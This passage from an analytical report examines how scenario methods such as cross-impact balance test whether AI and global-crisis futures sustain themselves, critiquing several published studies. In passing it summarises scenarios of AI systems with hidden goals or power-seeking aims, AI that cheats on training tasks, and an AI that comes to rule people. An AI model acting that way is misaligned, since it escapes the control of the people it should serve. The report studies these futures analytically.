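One obvious omission is *verification*, or whether rivals can check that the others are keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that political will is not enough for coordination because a country may break its word. It argues that verification makes coordination possible even between countries that deeply distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a severe shock could quickly bring even rivals together, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, but they might still cooperate only if they could verify compliance.

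We keep the score of −1 from successful alignment to coordination and add verification, which is either *in force* or *absent*. Verification in force contributes +2 towards coordination. Coordination contributes +1 towards verification being in force, and a race contributes −1. All other scores to and from verification are 0.

Two of the 16 scenarios are now consistent. The first is the good world with verification in force. Its competition balance is +1, the sum of 0 from the slow takeoff, −1 from successful alignment and +2 from verification. Its verification balance is also +1, and takeoff and alignment still have +2 each. The second is the bad world without verification, which has a competition balance of −2 and a verification balance of −1. The good world is therefore consistent again, although the score that ruled it out has not changed.

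Under pair exclusion, by contrast, the new variable splits each of the four compatible scenarios into one with verification and one without, giving eight in total unless the panel excludes further pairs.

The way back to the good world is narrow. Under both the global and the local rule, it is certain only from the four scenarios that begin with both coordination and verification in force:

| Matrix | Scenarios | Consistent | Basin weights, global rule | Basin weights, local rule |
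|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | good 1, bad 7 | good 3, bad 4, tied 1 |
| One score changed | 8 | 1 | bad 8 | bad 8 |
| One score changed, verification added | 16 | 2 | good 4, bad 6, cycle 6 | good 4, bad 8, tied 4 |

The six scenarios in the cycle end up alternating between two worlds in which alignment fails. One has a slow takeoff, a race and verification in force, and the other has a fast takeoff, coordination and no verification. The cycle is probably an artefact of changing all the variables at once, since it disappears under the local rule.

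### How much verification would have to achieve

Assigning verification a score of +2 is easy, but the good world depends on that score. At +1 the good world remains consistent only through a tie, and at 0 it is inconsistent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to examine when verification would have enough effect.

Two countries, one six months behind the other, consider a pause in AI development. Each can pause or advance in secret. If both pause, each receives a payoff of 2.5, and if both advance, each receives 1. If only one advances, it receives 3.2 and the other receives 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to advance.

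Monitoring changes this if it catches cheating often enough. A cheat who is caught in time faces a race and gets 1 instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when

1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. In Gan's example, that much monitoring costs each country about 0.86 at the start of the pause. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so both countries are willing to pay. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would not be, and no agreement would be possible from the outset. Even when they are willing, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, just as the bad world remains consistent in the matrix with verification.

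The effect of verification also changes over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up with the leader. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors would have 12 months to discover the cheating. After two years of pause, they would have less than six. Faster inspection is more expensive, and in the example the agreement is no longer worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

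Gan's payoffs and the scores in the matrix are assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. But the model gives reason to doubt that one score can describe verification for the whole life of an agreement. A careful panel might score it at +2 for the first year and 0 for the third, in which case the good world would be consistent with the first score but not with the second.

### What a count can settle

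Changing one score cut the share of consistent scenarios that are good from one half to zero, and adding a variable to the matrix brought it back to one half. Either change would be easy to defend in a workshop. Finding a good world in a single matrix, or finding none, is therefore equally weak evidence about whether such a world could exist.

The method can also be abused, because anyone who dislikes a result can keep adding variables until it changes. Weimer-Jehle's proof that CIB can represent any finite system implies that this will always work eventually. A panel can guard against it by choosing its variables and scores before anyone solves the matrix, and by looking as hard for omitted variables that would make a good world inconsistent as for those that would make it consistent.

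## What studies of AI futures have enumerated and discarded

The worked example had eight scenarios, but published studies have started from far more. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) listed over 15 million combinations to map the dangers of advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) listed 512 combinations for a set of policy scenarios at the Centre for Future Generations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) listed 5,760 possible versions of Earth a thousand years from now, to give astronomers ideas about what technology on other planets might look like.

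All three groups used some form of morphological analysis. None scored how strongly one state promotes or hinders another, so they could not test whether their worlds would sustain themselves.

| Study | Variables | Scenarios | What the authors removed | Remaining | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | repeated and inconsistent pairs | 1,120 pairs | 4 futures |
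| Özcan and colleagues | 9 | 512 | four combinations of states | 210 scenarios | 5 scenarios with 10 endings |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | 8 | 5,760 | 58 of 133 pairs, then 17 of 33 larger combinations | 16 scenarios | 10 scenarios |

The figure of 210 is a recount based on the Centre's printed rules. None of the three figures for the number left after discarding is a good estimate of how many futures are consistent, for reasons that differ by study.

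### Worlds missing from the start

One variable in the morphological field that Kilian and colleagues built is the main technical safety problem. Its three states are AI systems with the wrong goals, systems that seek power, and systems with hidden goals that developers cannot detect. No state represents successful alignment, so all 15 million scenarios contain a serious alignment problem.

Another variable, the dominant type of risk, has a state called "misuse", whose definition includes alignment being under control. A third of the scenarios include that state, and each of them also includes one of the three alignment problems. A panel that checked pairs against the definitions would have noticed the conflict. The authors concede that the states of several variables are not mutually exclusive.

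The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate variables and kept nine, each of which is either true or false:

- AI agents can reliably do multi-step office tasks;
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold;
- guardrails prevent large-scale misuse;
- a method exists for aligning systems too advanced for people to judge;
- the United States has a narrow lead over China;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others;
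- anyone can download very powerful models (known as open-weight models);
- the American and Chinese governments are in an escalating race;
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have a binding safety agreement.

Takeoff speed is not one of the variables. The Centre considered including a sudden takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but dropped it because its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. The Centre wanted variables that were as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios. That makes sense for storytelling, but the link between takeoff speed and alignment is central to the argument about takeoff, and without it the 512 combinations cannot show whether alignment is compatible with a sudden takeoff.

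Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume that humans have not gone extinct. They also leave out civilisations on the verge of a sudden turning point, because an astronomer would be unlikely to observe one at that moment. Both choices suit their purpose, but because of the first, nobody can use their results to estimate how often a technological civilisation destroys itself.

### Averages that cannot detect a contradiction

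Kilian and colleagues surveyed people at AI companies, universities, government bodies and organisations concerned with existential risk, as well as people on AI alignment forums. They received 79 responses on how likely each state was and 42 on how great its impact would be. They suggest that fewer people answered the impact questions because these called for speculation and value judgements. Respondents rated each state by itself and were told to leave the connections between states for later.

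The later step averaged likelihood ratings. AGI was rated 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies deliberately race, was rated 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. Nobody was asked whether AGI and a competitive takeoff are compatible, and averaging their ratings doesn't show whether they are.

For two other pairs, averaging the ratings makes a contradictory combination look more likely than a consistent one. In the survey, "low capability" means AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, and "fast takeoff" means AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. These contradict each other, yet their ratings of 0.27 and 0.45 average 0.36. Low capability and a slow takeoff fit together naturally, but their ratings average only 0.30.

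The averages are not probabilities either. The joint probability of AGI and a competitive takeoff could not exceed 0.51, the lower of the two ratings. The ratings for the four kinds of takeoff add up to 1.88, although only one kind can occur.

The consistency check probably removed nothing of substance. The 14 variables have 46 states in the published table (the text says 47), and these form 981 pairs of states from different variables. An appendix adds a question about three forms that superintelligence might take, which would bring the number of pairs to 1,119. The study reports keeping 1,120. Most likely, it included the extra question, removed duplicates and pairs within a single variable, and kept nearly everything else. If so, it did not show any of the 15 million scenarios to be inconsistent.

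The study also includes correlations between ratings. A correlation may reflect respondents' views on whether two states belong together, but it can also reflect differences between groups of respondents. For example, fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with advanced AI being more than 40 years away, although nothing prevents a fast takeoff in 2070. The correlation probably reflects two camps, one that expects AI to arrive soon and suddenly and one that expects neither.

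### The mildest future is the one without AGI

Kilian and colleagues reduced 1,120 pairs to a few futures using *k-means clustering*, which sorts items into groups with similar values. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and they chose four. The procedure separated low scores from high ones. Kilian and colleagues then assigned states to each group and wrote a description. A future in this study is therefore mostly a set of states with similar ratings.

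| Future | Advanced AI arrives | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | after about 2062 | low capability, slow takeoff, countries turn inward |
| Accelerating Change | about 2042 to 2062 | several centres of AI power, corporate monopolies |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | about 2042 to 2062 | many interacting AI systems, corporate monopolies |
| Emergence | before 2042 | fast takeoff, arms race, power-seeking AI |

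The paper calls Balancing Act preferable to the other three, partly because high-level AI is not imminent in it. Respondents rated the impact of AI more than 40 years away at 0.34, compared with 0.78 for AI within 20 years, so a mild future was likely to be one with distant AI. Balancing Act is evidence that experts expect less disruption before AGI than after it, but it does not describe a mild world that has AGI. Progress since 2022 has also ruled out its low-capability state.

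More surprisingly, cooperation appears in none of the published descriptions of the four futures. It was one of four states the survey offered for competition. Of the others, monopoly appears in two futures, and isolation and an arms race in one each. Respondents rated the likelihood of cooperation at 0.37, higher than low capability or a slow takeoff, both of which are part of Balancing Act. They also gave it one of the lowest impact ratings in the survey, 0.13, compared with 0.60 for isolation. On those ratings, cooperation seems a better candidate than isolation for the mildest future. The study had no test that could have ruled cooperation out, though a reader who sees only the four futures might assume it did.

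### Contradictory, unlikely or merely irrelevant

The Centre for Future Generations is more open about what it discarded. It printed four combinations of states and a reason for removing each:

- *No automated AI research and no scalable alignment.* Alignment matters less if AI stays less capable.
- *A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without a safety agreement.* The first two cannot both hold unless countries coordinate.
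- *Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.* Misuse is more relevant to policy.
- *An escalating race without automated AI research.* Governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without very rapid gains.

Counting the survivors is easy because the rules divide the variables into groups that do not overlap. Automated research, alignment and the race form eight combinations, and five of them pass the first and last rules. The front-runner, the American lead and the agreement also form eight, and seven pass. Open-weight models and guardrails form four, and three pass. The rules never mention office agents, so both states of that variable remain. The total is

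5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210,

or 41 per cent of the 512.

The Centre's rules on alignment and open-weight models exclude combinations for relevance rather than consistency. Without these two rules, 6 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 336 combinations would remain. In total, the Centre's rules discard 302 combinations, 126 of them only because they seemed less useful to discuss. That is a legitimate choice when writing scenarios that have to be readable.

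The rule on open-weight models matters most here. The Centre says it excluded the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but to focus on misuse and keep the set manageable. With the other three rules in force, this rule removes 70 scenarios. In these, anyone can download very powerful AI and no mass harm follows, so quite a few may be tolerable. Someone who studied only the remaining scenarios would see large-scale misuse in every world with powerful open-weight models, and might mistake this effect of the rule for a finding.

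The Centre also made a slip in writing down the rule. Its formula excludes open-weight models with *failed* guardrails, the combination that the text says to keep. Either version removes a quarter of the field, so the count stays at 210, but different worlds survive.

The other three rules have problems too. Read literally, the rule on alignment implies that every surviving scenario without automated AI research has solved the problem of aligning superhuman systems, even though those worlds never build them. The Centre presumably meant that the alignment variable can be ignored in such worlds. Its own "Plateau" scenario, where AI stalls and still cheats on its training tasks, looks much more like the discarded combination, in which alignment is unsolved, than the kept one.

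The effect of the rule on front-runners depends on how "narrow" is defined. In its list of variables, the Centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year. The exclusion then follows almost by definition, because an American company a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China. But in explaining the rule, the Centre describes the lead as *at least* a year. A single American company far ahead of its rivals then satisfies both conditions, and the rule excludes a world that many people consider quite likely.

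The rule on the arms race is a forecast, and the Centre's own fiction gives reason to doubt it. In the "Arms race" scenario, both governments start large secret projects in 2026 after an AI system shows a breakthrough in hacking. Hacking ability is evidently enough to start the race, since AI doesn't take over most of the programming for the American project until late 2027. If a panel dropped this rule as well as the two about relevance, 448 combinations would remain.

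A stricter panel could instead lower the count. In 84 of the 210 survivors, AI can speed up the whole of AI research threefold but cannot reliably do the office tasks of an average job. AI abilities are uneven enough that this might happen for a while, but a panel could reasonably call it inconsistent. Excluding it would leave 126 survivors. Defensible judgements about the same nine variables can therefore leave anything from 126 to 448 survivors, or from about a quarter to seven-eighths of the field.

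### A stricter test with a longer horizon

Haqq-Misra and colleagues came closest to a full cross-consistency assessment. They asked the language model Claude to draft arguments for and against the consistency of each pair, then rated the pairs themselves on a scale from 0 to 3. They report that Claude saved a lot of time but made some mistakes they had to correct.

They worked with two fields. The first has three variables: whether most resources are scarce, whether one actor, a few, everyone or nobody rules, and whether society is hierarchical. It contains 16 combinations and 20 pairs. The authors rejected the eight pairs that scored below 2, and three combinations survived:

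- scarcity and a hierarchy under one ruler;
- scarcity and a hierarchy under a few rulers;
- abundance and an egalitarian society in which everyone shares power.

The second field describes technology with five variables, including where most of it is located and whether machines can act without people. It has 360 combinations and 113 pairs. The threshold here was the top score of 3, which removed 50 pairs and left 11 combinations. Pairs scoring 2 were therefore kept in the first field but rejected in the second. Some of the 349 discarded combinations may have failed only because the threshold was higher.

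Joining the two sets of survivors gives 33 scenarios. The study did not score the other 136 pairs of states, each of which links the first field to the second. Each surviving combination already had a guiding myth, such as "philosopher-king" or "technology flees Earth", and 17 of the 33 scenarios were rejected because their two myths were judged unable to belong to one civilisation. Merging similar scenarios among the other 16 produced the final ten.

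This last step particularly affects post-AGI worlds. Four of the 11 technology combinations include machines that act without people. All four were rejected both for a world under one ruler and for a world under a few, which accounts for eight of the 17 rejections. In the final set, every world with fully autonomous machines also has abundant resources and widely shared political power.

Many people fear the opposite, that a dictator or a small group with autonomous machines would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. That fear may be exaggerated, but a clash of myths is a weak reason to discard it. The first field has a similar gap. Its surviving scenarios include neither a world in which everyone shares power while resources remain scarce nor one in which a few people rule over abundance.

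In Ritchey's experience, a large part of a long-term field often survives. This study looks a thousand years ahead but keeps only 16 of 5,760 scenarios, or less than 0.3 per cent, which suggests confidence about a great deal. The study describes its method as a way to reduce bias, and its scores are published, so a critic can at least find the judgement to dispute.

They also write that nine of the ten scenarios could conceivably last over geological time, but they are more cautious when discussing the scenarios individually. They describe five as having reached a stable state, four as having uncertain prospects, and one, a worldwide autocracy, as heading for collapse. Two of the five stable worlds became stable only after losing much of their advanced technology in a collapse, so they would count as catastrophic in this report even though they last. The other three are a moderate high-technology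 society, a world of extensively re-engineered humans and planets, and a civilisation that has moved most of its technology off Earth.

Those verdicts come from the stories. Claude drafted a description of each world, and the authors revised it and worked out details such as population and land use. They did not test whether a world's economy would keep its politics in place, or vice versa. Finding three stable worlds without a collapse therefore shows only that the authors could describe three such worlds coherently. That is still useful, because critics who think such worlds are impossible now have specific descriptions to attack.

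### From surviving combinations to published endings

Enumeration influenced the Centre for Future Generations' published scenarios less than the method might suggest. The Centre grouped the surviving combinations by similarity into ten initial narratives, a number it thought readers could manage, and dropped variations that would not change the lesson for policymakers. About 20 outside experts then commented, and the team revised the narratives over several months. The Centre arranged the five final scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and did not assign them probabilities.

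One revision is directly relevant to whether good worlds are rare. The team had assumed that an escalating race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but reviewers objected that the rivals might act with more restraint, so the team added an ending in which they do. The combinations that passed the filter had not determined how a race ends, and the team had chosen war because it was the first outcome that came to mind.

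While the Centre was at work, the UK Government Office for Science published a set of AI scenarios for 2030 that was also built with morphological analysis. The Centre took this as support for its choice of method, but it doesn't independently support the results.

The full stories are in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. The next table classifies their ten endings by whether AGI exists and whether a catastrophe has happened.

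| Scenario | Ending | Story stops | AGI by then? | Catastrophe by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | 2029 | no | no |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | 2029 | no | no |
| Big AI | The agent economy | 2028 | no | no |
| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | 2028 | no | no |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | 2032 | yes | no |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | 2031 | nearly | no |
| Arms race | Hot war | 2028 | no | undecided |
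| Arms race | Multipolar world | 2029 | unclear | no |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | 2032 | yes | undecided |
| Take-off | Loss of control | 2196 | yes | yes |

Seven of the ten endings are free of catastrophe, but four of those seven have no AGI. The "Plateau" scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026, has already failed as a forecast. "Unstable pause" ends as both superpowers begin to relax their limits on systems that nobody knows how to align. "Multipolar world" depends on a truce that neither side can fully verify.

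The two undecided cases are hard to classify for different reasons. "Hot war" ends with the United States threatening to treat another attack on its data centres as a nuclear first strike, without showing what China does. In "The cognitive revolution", people are healthy and rich and still have a say in what happens, but machines run the economy, some of them pursue their own aims, and many people feel they have lost control. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether people could still overrule the machines, which the story leaves open. "Loss of control" is easier to classify because an AI system rules people, who survive in comfortable enclaves they can never leave.

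That leaves "Licensed utopia" as the only ending that clearly both includes AGI and avoids catastrophe. In it, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and then solve alignment. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries agree to license advanced AI, with inspections and a tax whose revenue they share. The story covers about a year of this arrangement, during which a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model.

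Of the 210 worlds that passed the Centre's filter, 24 combine automated AI research, scalable alignment and a binding safety agreement with no escalating race. Twelve of these also have AI agents that can do ordinary office work. The twelve differ in whether one developer is far ahead, how close China is to the United States, whether powerful models are free to download and whether guardrails work. The Centre wrote a story about only one world of this type, though some of the twelve may be unstable or turn out badly.

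## What the methods found for climate and global crises

Outside AI, researchers have used cross-impact balances to test whether the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios, and the scenarios in a model of the world around 2040, would sustain themselves. The climate study found a bad kind of future that experts had neglected. The world model has about ten consistent futures, one of them very good, and its developers have drawn stronger conclusions from this than the method supports.

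### The futures that climate experts neglected

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It contains four storylines about how the world might develop. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 quantified scenarios. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid" and gave none a probability.

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) used CIB to check the IPCC's storylines. It found that their consistency varied widely and that the set under-represented carbon-intensive futures.

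Vanessa Schweizer did an earlier version of the analysis for her doctorate, and she describes it in more detail in the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends well, while others described transitions that the world might pass through but would not stay in. She concluded that the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of the long term, despite what the IPCC had said. Her results are grades of plausibility rather than passes and failures, and a scenario with a low grade could still occur for a decade or two.

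She also changed the scores to see which results depended on them. Highly carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the IPCC's set, remained perfectly consistent. The lowest-emission scenarios became substantially more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on energy systems.

Schweizer suggests scenario writers overlook important futures because they imagine worlds too much like the present. She also says her result anticipated observations of emissions growing at the highest rates the IPCC had considered. But the papers she cites for those observations date from 2006 to 2008, before she finished her dissertation in 2010, so this doesn't count as a successful forecast. She describes the work as only a first step towards assigning probabilities.

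Kemp-Benedict (2012) welcomed the finding in *Telling better stories*, judging that CIB should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios, especially when combined with techniques that ensure variety. That next round, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, includes a carbon-intensive world, which Kriegler (2017) describes under the name "Fossil-Fueled Development". Elmar Kriegler worked on both this study and the one that produced the finding, but that is weak evidence that the earlier study led to the later one, since there were other reasons to study a world that burns a lot of coal.

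The new pathway does not show that a carbon-intensive future is likely. If solar power becomes cheaper than coal, the scores that made that future consistent no longer apply.

The climate case shows that neglected futures can be bad. If analysts of post-AGI worlds have examined only a few combinations of takeoff speed, alignment and competition, they may have missed lasting bad worlds as well as lasting good ones. Finding that a scenario space is underexplored is therefore not evidence that it contains a larger share of good worlds than it appears to.

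### A model of the world in 2040

Schweizer later worked on a much larger CIB study at the Cascade Institute. In *Polycrisis Core Model*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) model the "polycrisis", their term for global crises that overlap and make one another worse. The model has five social variables (economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six material ones (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology), each with three to five states. The 45 states form 4,050,000 scenarios and require 1,832 scores.

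In this model, a score of 3 marks an influence the team is confident about, whereas in CIB it usually marks a strong influence. A weak influence that everyone accepts can therefore score higher than a strong one that is in doubt. A score of 0 may mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel, or that the team was too uncertain to judge, in which case the model treats the influence as if it did not exist.

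### Eleven consistent worlds, or six, or two

The August 2025 version has 11 consistent scenarios. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine similar ones as "Illiberal Decline", with slow growth, high inequality, autocracy or weakened democracy, and some form of organised violence. A tenth, "Mad Max", is a general collapse in which central states have largely disappeared. The eleventh, "Hope", has strong democracies, little violence, low inequality, and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming.

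The next table gives the basin weights under the global succession rule. It combines scenarios that differ in only one variable.

| World | Consistent scenarios | Differ only in | Basin weight | Share of all scenarios | Total impact score | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline: rival blocs, civil or proxy wars | 2 | climate | 1,490,084 | 36.8% | 61–62 | 0 |
| Decline: fragmented world, civil or proxy wars | 2 | climate | 1,198,741 | 29.6% | 58–62 | 0 |
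| Decline: fragmented world, failing transport | 3 | type of conflict | 178,868 | 4.4% | 61–63 | 0 |
| Decline: rival blocs, international war | 2 | type of government | 171,598 | 4.2% | 53–60 | 0 |
| Mad Max | 1 | – | 539,844 | 13.3% | 116 | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | – | 11,118 | 0.3% | 81 | 2 |

The weights add up to 3,590,253. The other 459,747 scenarios, about 11 per cent of the total, presumably end in cycles, which the published results don't describe. That is 41 times as many scenarios as lead to Hope.

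All nine scenarios of decline have a consistency value of 0, so they depend on ties. The ties arise because the scenarios are so alike. A variable's balance depends only on the other ten variables, so if two consistent scenarios differ in only one variable, two of its states must share the top score. For example, in the first row of the table, warming of 2.5 to 4 degrees and warming of more than 4 degrees have equal scores.

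Counting each group once leaves six worlds. If every state had to score strictly higher than its alternatives, only Mad Max and Hope would remain. The same matrix therefore gives one good world in 11, one in six or one in two, depending on the rule used to count consistent worlds.

The team's main finding, that ten of the 11 futures are worse than today, also rests on a stricter standard than avoiding catastrophe. The nine scenarios of decline are grim, but none involves extinction or the collapse of civilisation. By the looser standard, ten of the 11 futures avoid catastrophe, and about three-quarters of all scenarios lead to one of them. Some of these futures might still collapse later, since a world at war or with more than 4 degrees of warming could change in ways that fixed scores don't capture.

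### A wide basin and a firm one

The weight of the good world has changed in every published account of the model:

| Date | Consistent scenarios | Weight of the good world | Weight of the collapse world | Total impact scores, good and collapse | Succession rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 11,118 | 539,844 | 81 and 116 | global |
| November 2025 | 11 | about 100,000 | about 500,000 | not given | not given |
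| April 2026 | 11 | 51,733 | 688,451 | 85 and 103 | allowed-local |
| August 2026 | 10 | about 67,000 | about 677,000 | not given | not given |

The November figures come from *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar by Thomas Homer-Dixon, the team's leader. He said that the choice of succession rule affects the outcomes.

*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) introduces the allowed-local rule, which is the local rule with a ban on jumps that the team considers impossible. For example, global health cannot go from a high burden of disease to a low one without passing through a medium one. Some permitted moves are asymmetrical. An economy can fall from guided growth into an unintended contraction in one step, but needs two to return.

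The new rule may well have widened the good world's basin. In the three-variable example, switching from the global to the local rule raised the good world's weight from 1 to 3. But the team also changed the matrix. Hope's total impact score rose from 81 to 85, although its states stayed the same apart from a change of name. The succession rule can't explain that rise, because the total depends only on the matrix scores and the scenario. The collapse world now relies mostly on fossil fuels, whereas it previously had a low-carbon energy contraction. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the basin's growth from 11,118 to 51,733 is due to the rule.

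A succession rule cannot explain the later fall from 11 consistent scenarios to ten, because these rules do not affect which scenarios are consistent. The team must have revised its scores or states again.

In every version, the collapse world has a wider basin than the good world, though the ratio fell from about 49 to 1 in August 2025 to about 10 to 1 a year later. The collapse world also has the higher total impact score in both versions that report one. Homer-Dixon treats this score as the depth of a basin, and thus as a measure of how well a world resists disturbance. On that reading, the collapse world is both easier to reach and harder to leave than the good world.

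The consistency values from August 2025 suggest the opposite. The least secure variable in Hope leads its nearest alternative by 2 points, compared with only 1 in Mad Max. A high total can hide a weak variable, as it did for the five acquaintances. The weakest variable is probably a better guide than the total to how well a scenario would resist a small disturbance.

Kemp-Benedict and colleagues' disturbance test could settle the matter. In their small example, a scenario with free trade became unstable under a disturbance of 1 point, while a similar one with mixed trade stayed stable until the disturbance reached 3. In the world model, a disturbance of 2 points would push both Hope and Mad Max out of at least one of their states. Succession would then show whether they recovered.

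### The matrix that Claude wrote

Homer-Dixon reports in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* that his team also taught Anthropic's Claude the structure and mathematics of the model and asked it to write its own matrix, with a justification for each score. After eight hours, Claude had produced a matrix in which 40 per cent of the scores were identical to the team's and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's matrix has six consistent scenarios, of which five are bad and one is nearly identical to Hope.

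The agreement on individual scores is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who picked numbers from −3 to +3 at random would come within one point of each other 39 per cent of the time. They would agree more often if both preferred small numbers. For example, if each scored 40 per cent of the cells 0, 40 per cent ±1, 15 per cent ±2 and 5 per cent ±3, but placed these scores at random, they would be within one point in 64 per cent of cells.

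The disagreements are more informative. The good world remains even though about 1,100 of the 1,832 scores differ, about 250 of them by two points or more. In the worked example, changing one score by two points was enough to remove it.

Even unbiased errors in the scores accumulate in CIB, because the method compares sums. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect the errors to be mostly unbiased and therefore to cancel out, as they would in an average. To compare two states of one variable, CIB adds up ten scores for each. If every score is off by about one point at random, the difference between the two sums is typically off by √20, or about 4.5 points, which is more than twice Hope's smallest margin of 2 in August 2025. An error of one point is realistic, because the typical (root-mean-square) difference between Claude's scores and the team's is at least that large.

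Random errors of this size would probably have eliminated the good world, so its survival suggests that the two matrices share a broad pattern in which states promote others of the same kind, good or bad. On the wellbeing scale that the team published in April 2026, Hope has the best possible state in nine of the 11 variables, all except climate (2.5 to 4 degrees of warming) and world order. The 2025 version of Mad Max has the worst possible state in eight.

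A panel can produce such "bipolar" results by assuming that good things go together. The assumption may be largely right, since peaceful countries tend to be healthier and richer. But Claude learned from much the same literature that the team used, and Homer-Dixon does not say whether Claude had seen the team's scores or results. Claude's matrix is useful evidence that the good world does not depend on a few peculiar scores, but much weaker evidence that the shared pattern is correct.

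### From consistent to probable

In August 2025 Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote that consistent scenarios are "the world's most probable futures" because they are stable. The reasoning is that the world is under pressure to change while it is in an inconsistent scenario and stays where it is once it reaches a consistent one, so over time one would expect to find it in a consistent scenario.

Today's world is the only scenario that has definitely occurred, yet it fails the consistency test because, according to Homer-Dixon, it is one of about 1.8 million scenarios that lead to a world of continued deterioration. The world may always be in transition, because new technologies and shocks change the pressures before it can settle. The steps of succession don't represent set lengths of time, so the model doesn't imply that the world will settle by 2040.

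Basin weights do not supply the missing probabilities, because they count every starting point equally and the real world has only one starting point. If the world followed the succession rule from its current state, the outcome would certainly be the deteriorating world, whatever the size of the other basins.

A small basin can still be close to the current state of the world. Homer-Dixon finds a scenario that leads to Hope and is only two material and two social steps away. He proposes reaching such a scenario by 2040 and then relying on self-reinforcing influences to move the world the rest of the way to Hope. However, the number of steps doesn't measure how hard they are, since restoring strong democracy across the world might count as a single step.

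The team has become more careful in how it describes consistent worlds, but less careful in other claims. The August 2026 presentation calls these worlds "stable, and therefore plausible", and the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* web page calls them patterns the global system "could settle into". Both descriptions are easier to defend than "most probable". But the same presentation concludes that most of humanity's likely futures are bad, and in April Homer-Dixon wrote that the model shows the good world "is real". The calculation establishes only that one good combination of states is self-sustaining if the scores are right.

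Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their model coarse-grained and say that modellers' decisions are always somewhat arbitrary. They accept that their own values inevitably affect their judgement, especially of emotionally charged scenarios, and that turning expert intuition into numbers can remove nuance. They plan to publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that anyone can change the scores and run the model again.

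### AGI as one variable with three states

This model can represent advanced AI only through information technology, which can have a limited, managed or unmanaged rollout. In August 2025, four of the 11 consistent scenarios had a limited rollout, four an unmanaged one and three a managed one. The Hope scenario is one of the three with a managed rollout, but the other two have wars between rival blocs, so in this model a managed rollout can occur in a good world but does not guarantee one.

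We can learn little about AGI from this because the variable covers how far technology spreads and whether anyone manages it, but not takeoff speed or alignment. A misaligned superintelligence and a badly regulated social network would both count as an unmanaged rollout. None of the 4.05 million scenarios includes permanent loss of human control, so its absence from the results isn't evidence against it. The economy variable also has no state for explosive growth or for production without human labour.

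The method's arithmetic further limits the influence of AI. Only 126 of the 1,832 scores, about 7 per cent, describe how information technology affects everything else. Each score lies between −3 and +3 and is one of ten that make up the support for any given state, so a technology that ran the whole economy would have no more weight than transport.

AGI might also change how the other variables influence one another, and the scores in the information technology rows cannot represent that. In the webinar, Homer-Dixon said that there appears to be no way to reach the good world without democracy. That conclusion rests partly on scores for how economies and governments affect each other, and those scores may not hold once machines do most of the work.

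The August 2026 version names a "High-tech Autocracy" among its four key worlds. This world may be relevant to the concern that AI could entrench a dictatorship, but the model's variables do not distinguish an autocracy that controls AGI from one with good camera surveillance and no AGI.

Even so, the model would be a good starting point for a study of post-AGI worlds. An analyst could replace information technology with the three variables discussed earlier: takeoff speed (two states), alignment (two states) and competition (three states). This would raise the number of scenarios to 16.2 million and require 620 new scores, of which 32 would link the new variables to one another and 588 would link them to the other ten. A panel would also have to review the remaining 1,580 existing scores and judge which would still hold after AGI.

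## How many consistent futures chance alone would produce

In the Polycrisis Core Model, 11 of 4.05 million scenarios were consistent, or about one in 368,000. This tiny share is very weak evidence that lasting worlds are rare, because a matrix of random numbers would also leave only a few consistent scenarios, however many were tested.

### Variables as players

The comparison with chance builds on the parallel between consistent scenarios and Nash equilibria. *Social Network Games* (2012) describes *polymatrix games*, in which a player's payoff is a sum of amounts, one for each other player. Each amount depends only on the choices of the player and that other player.

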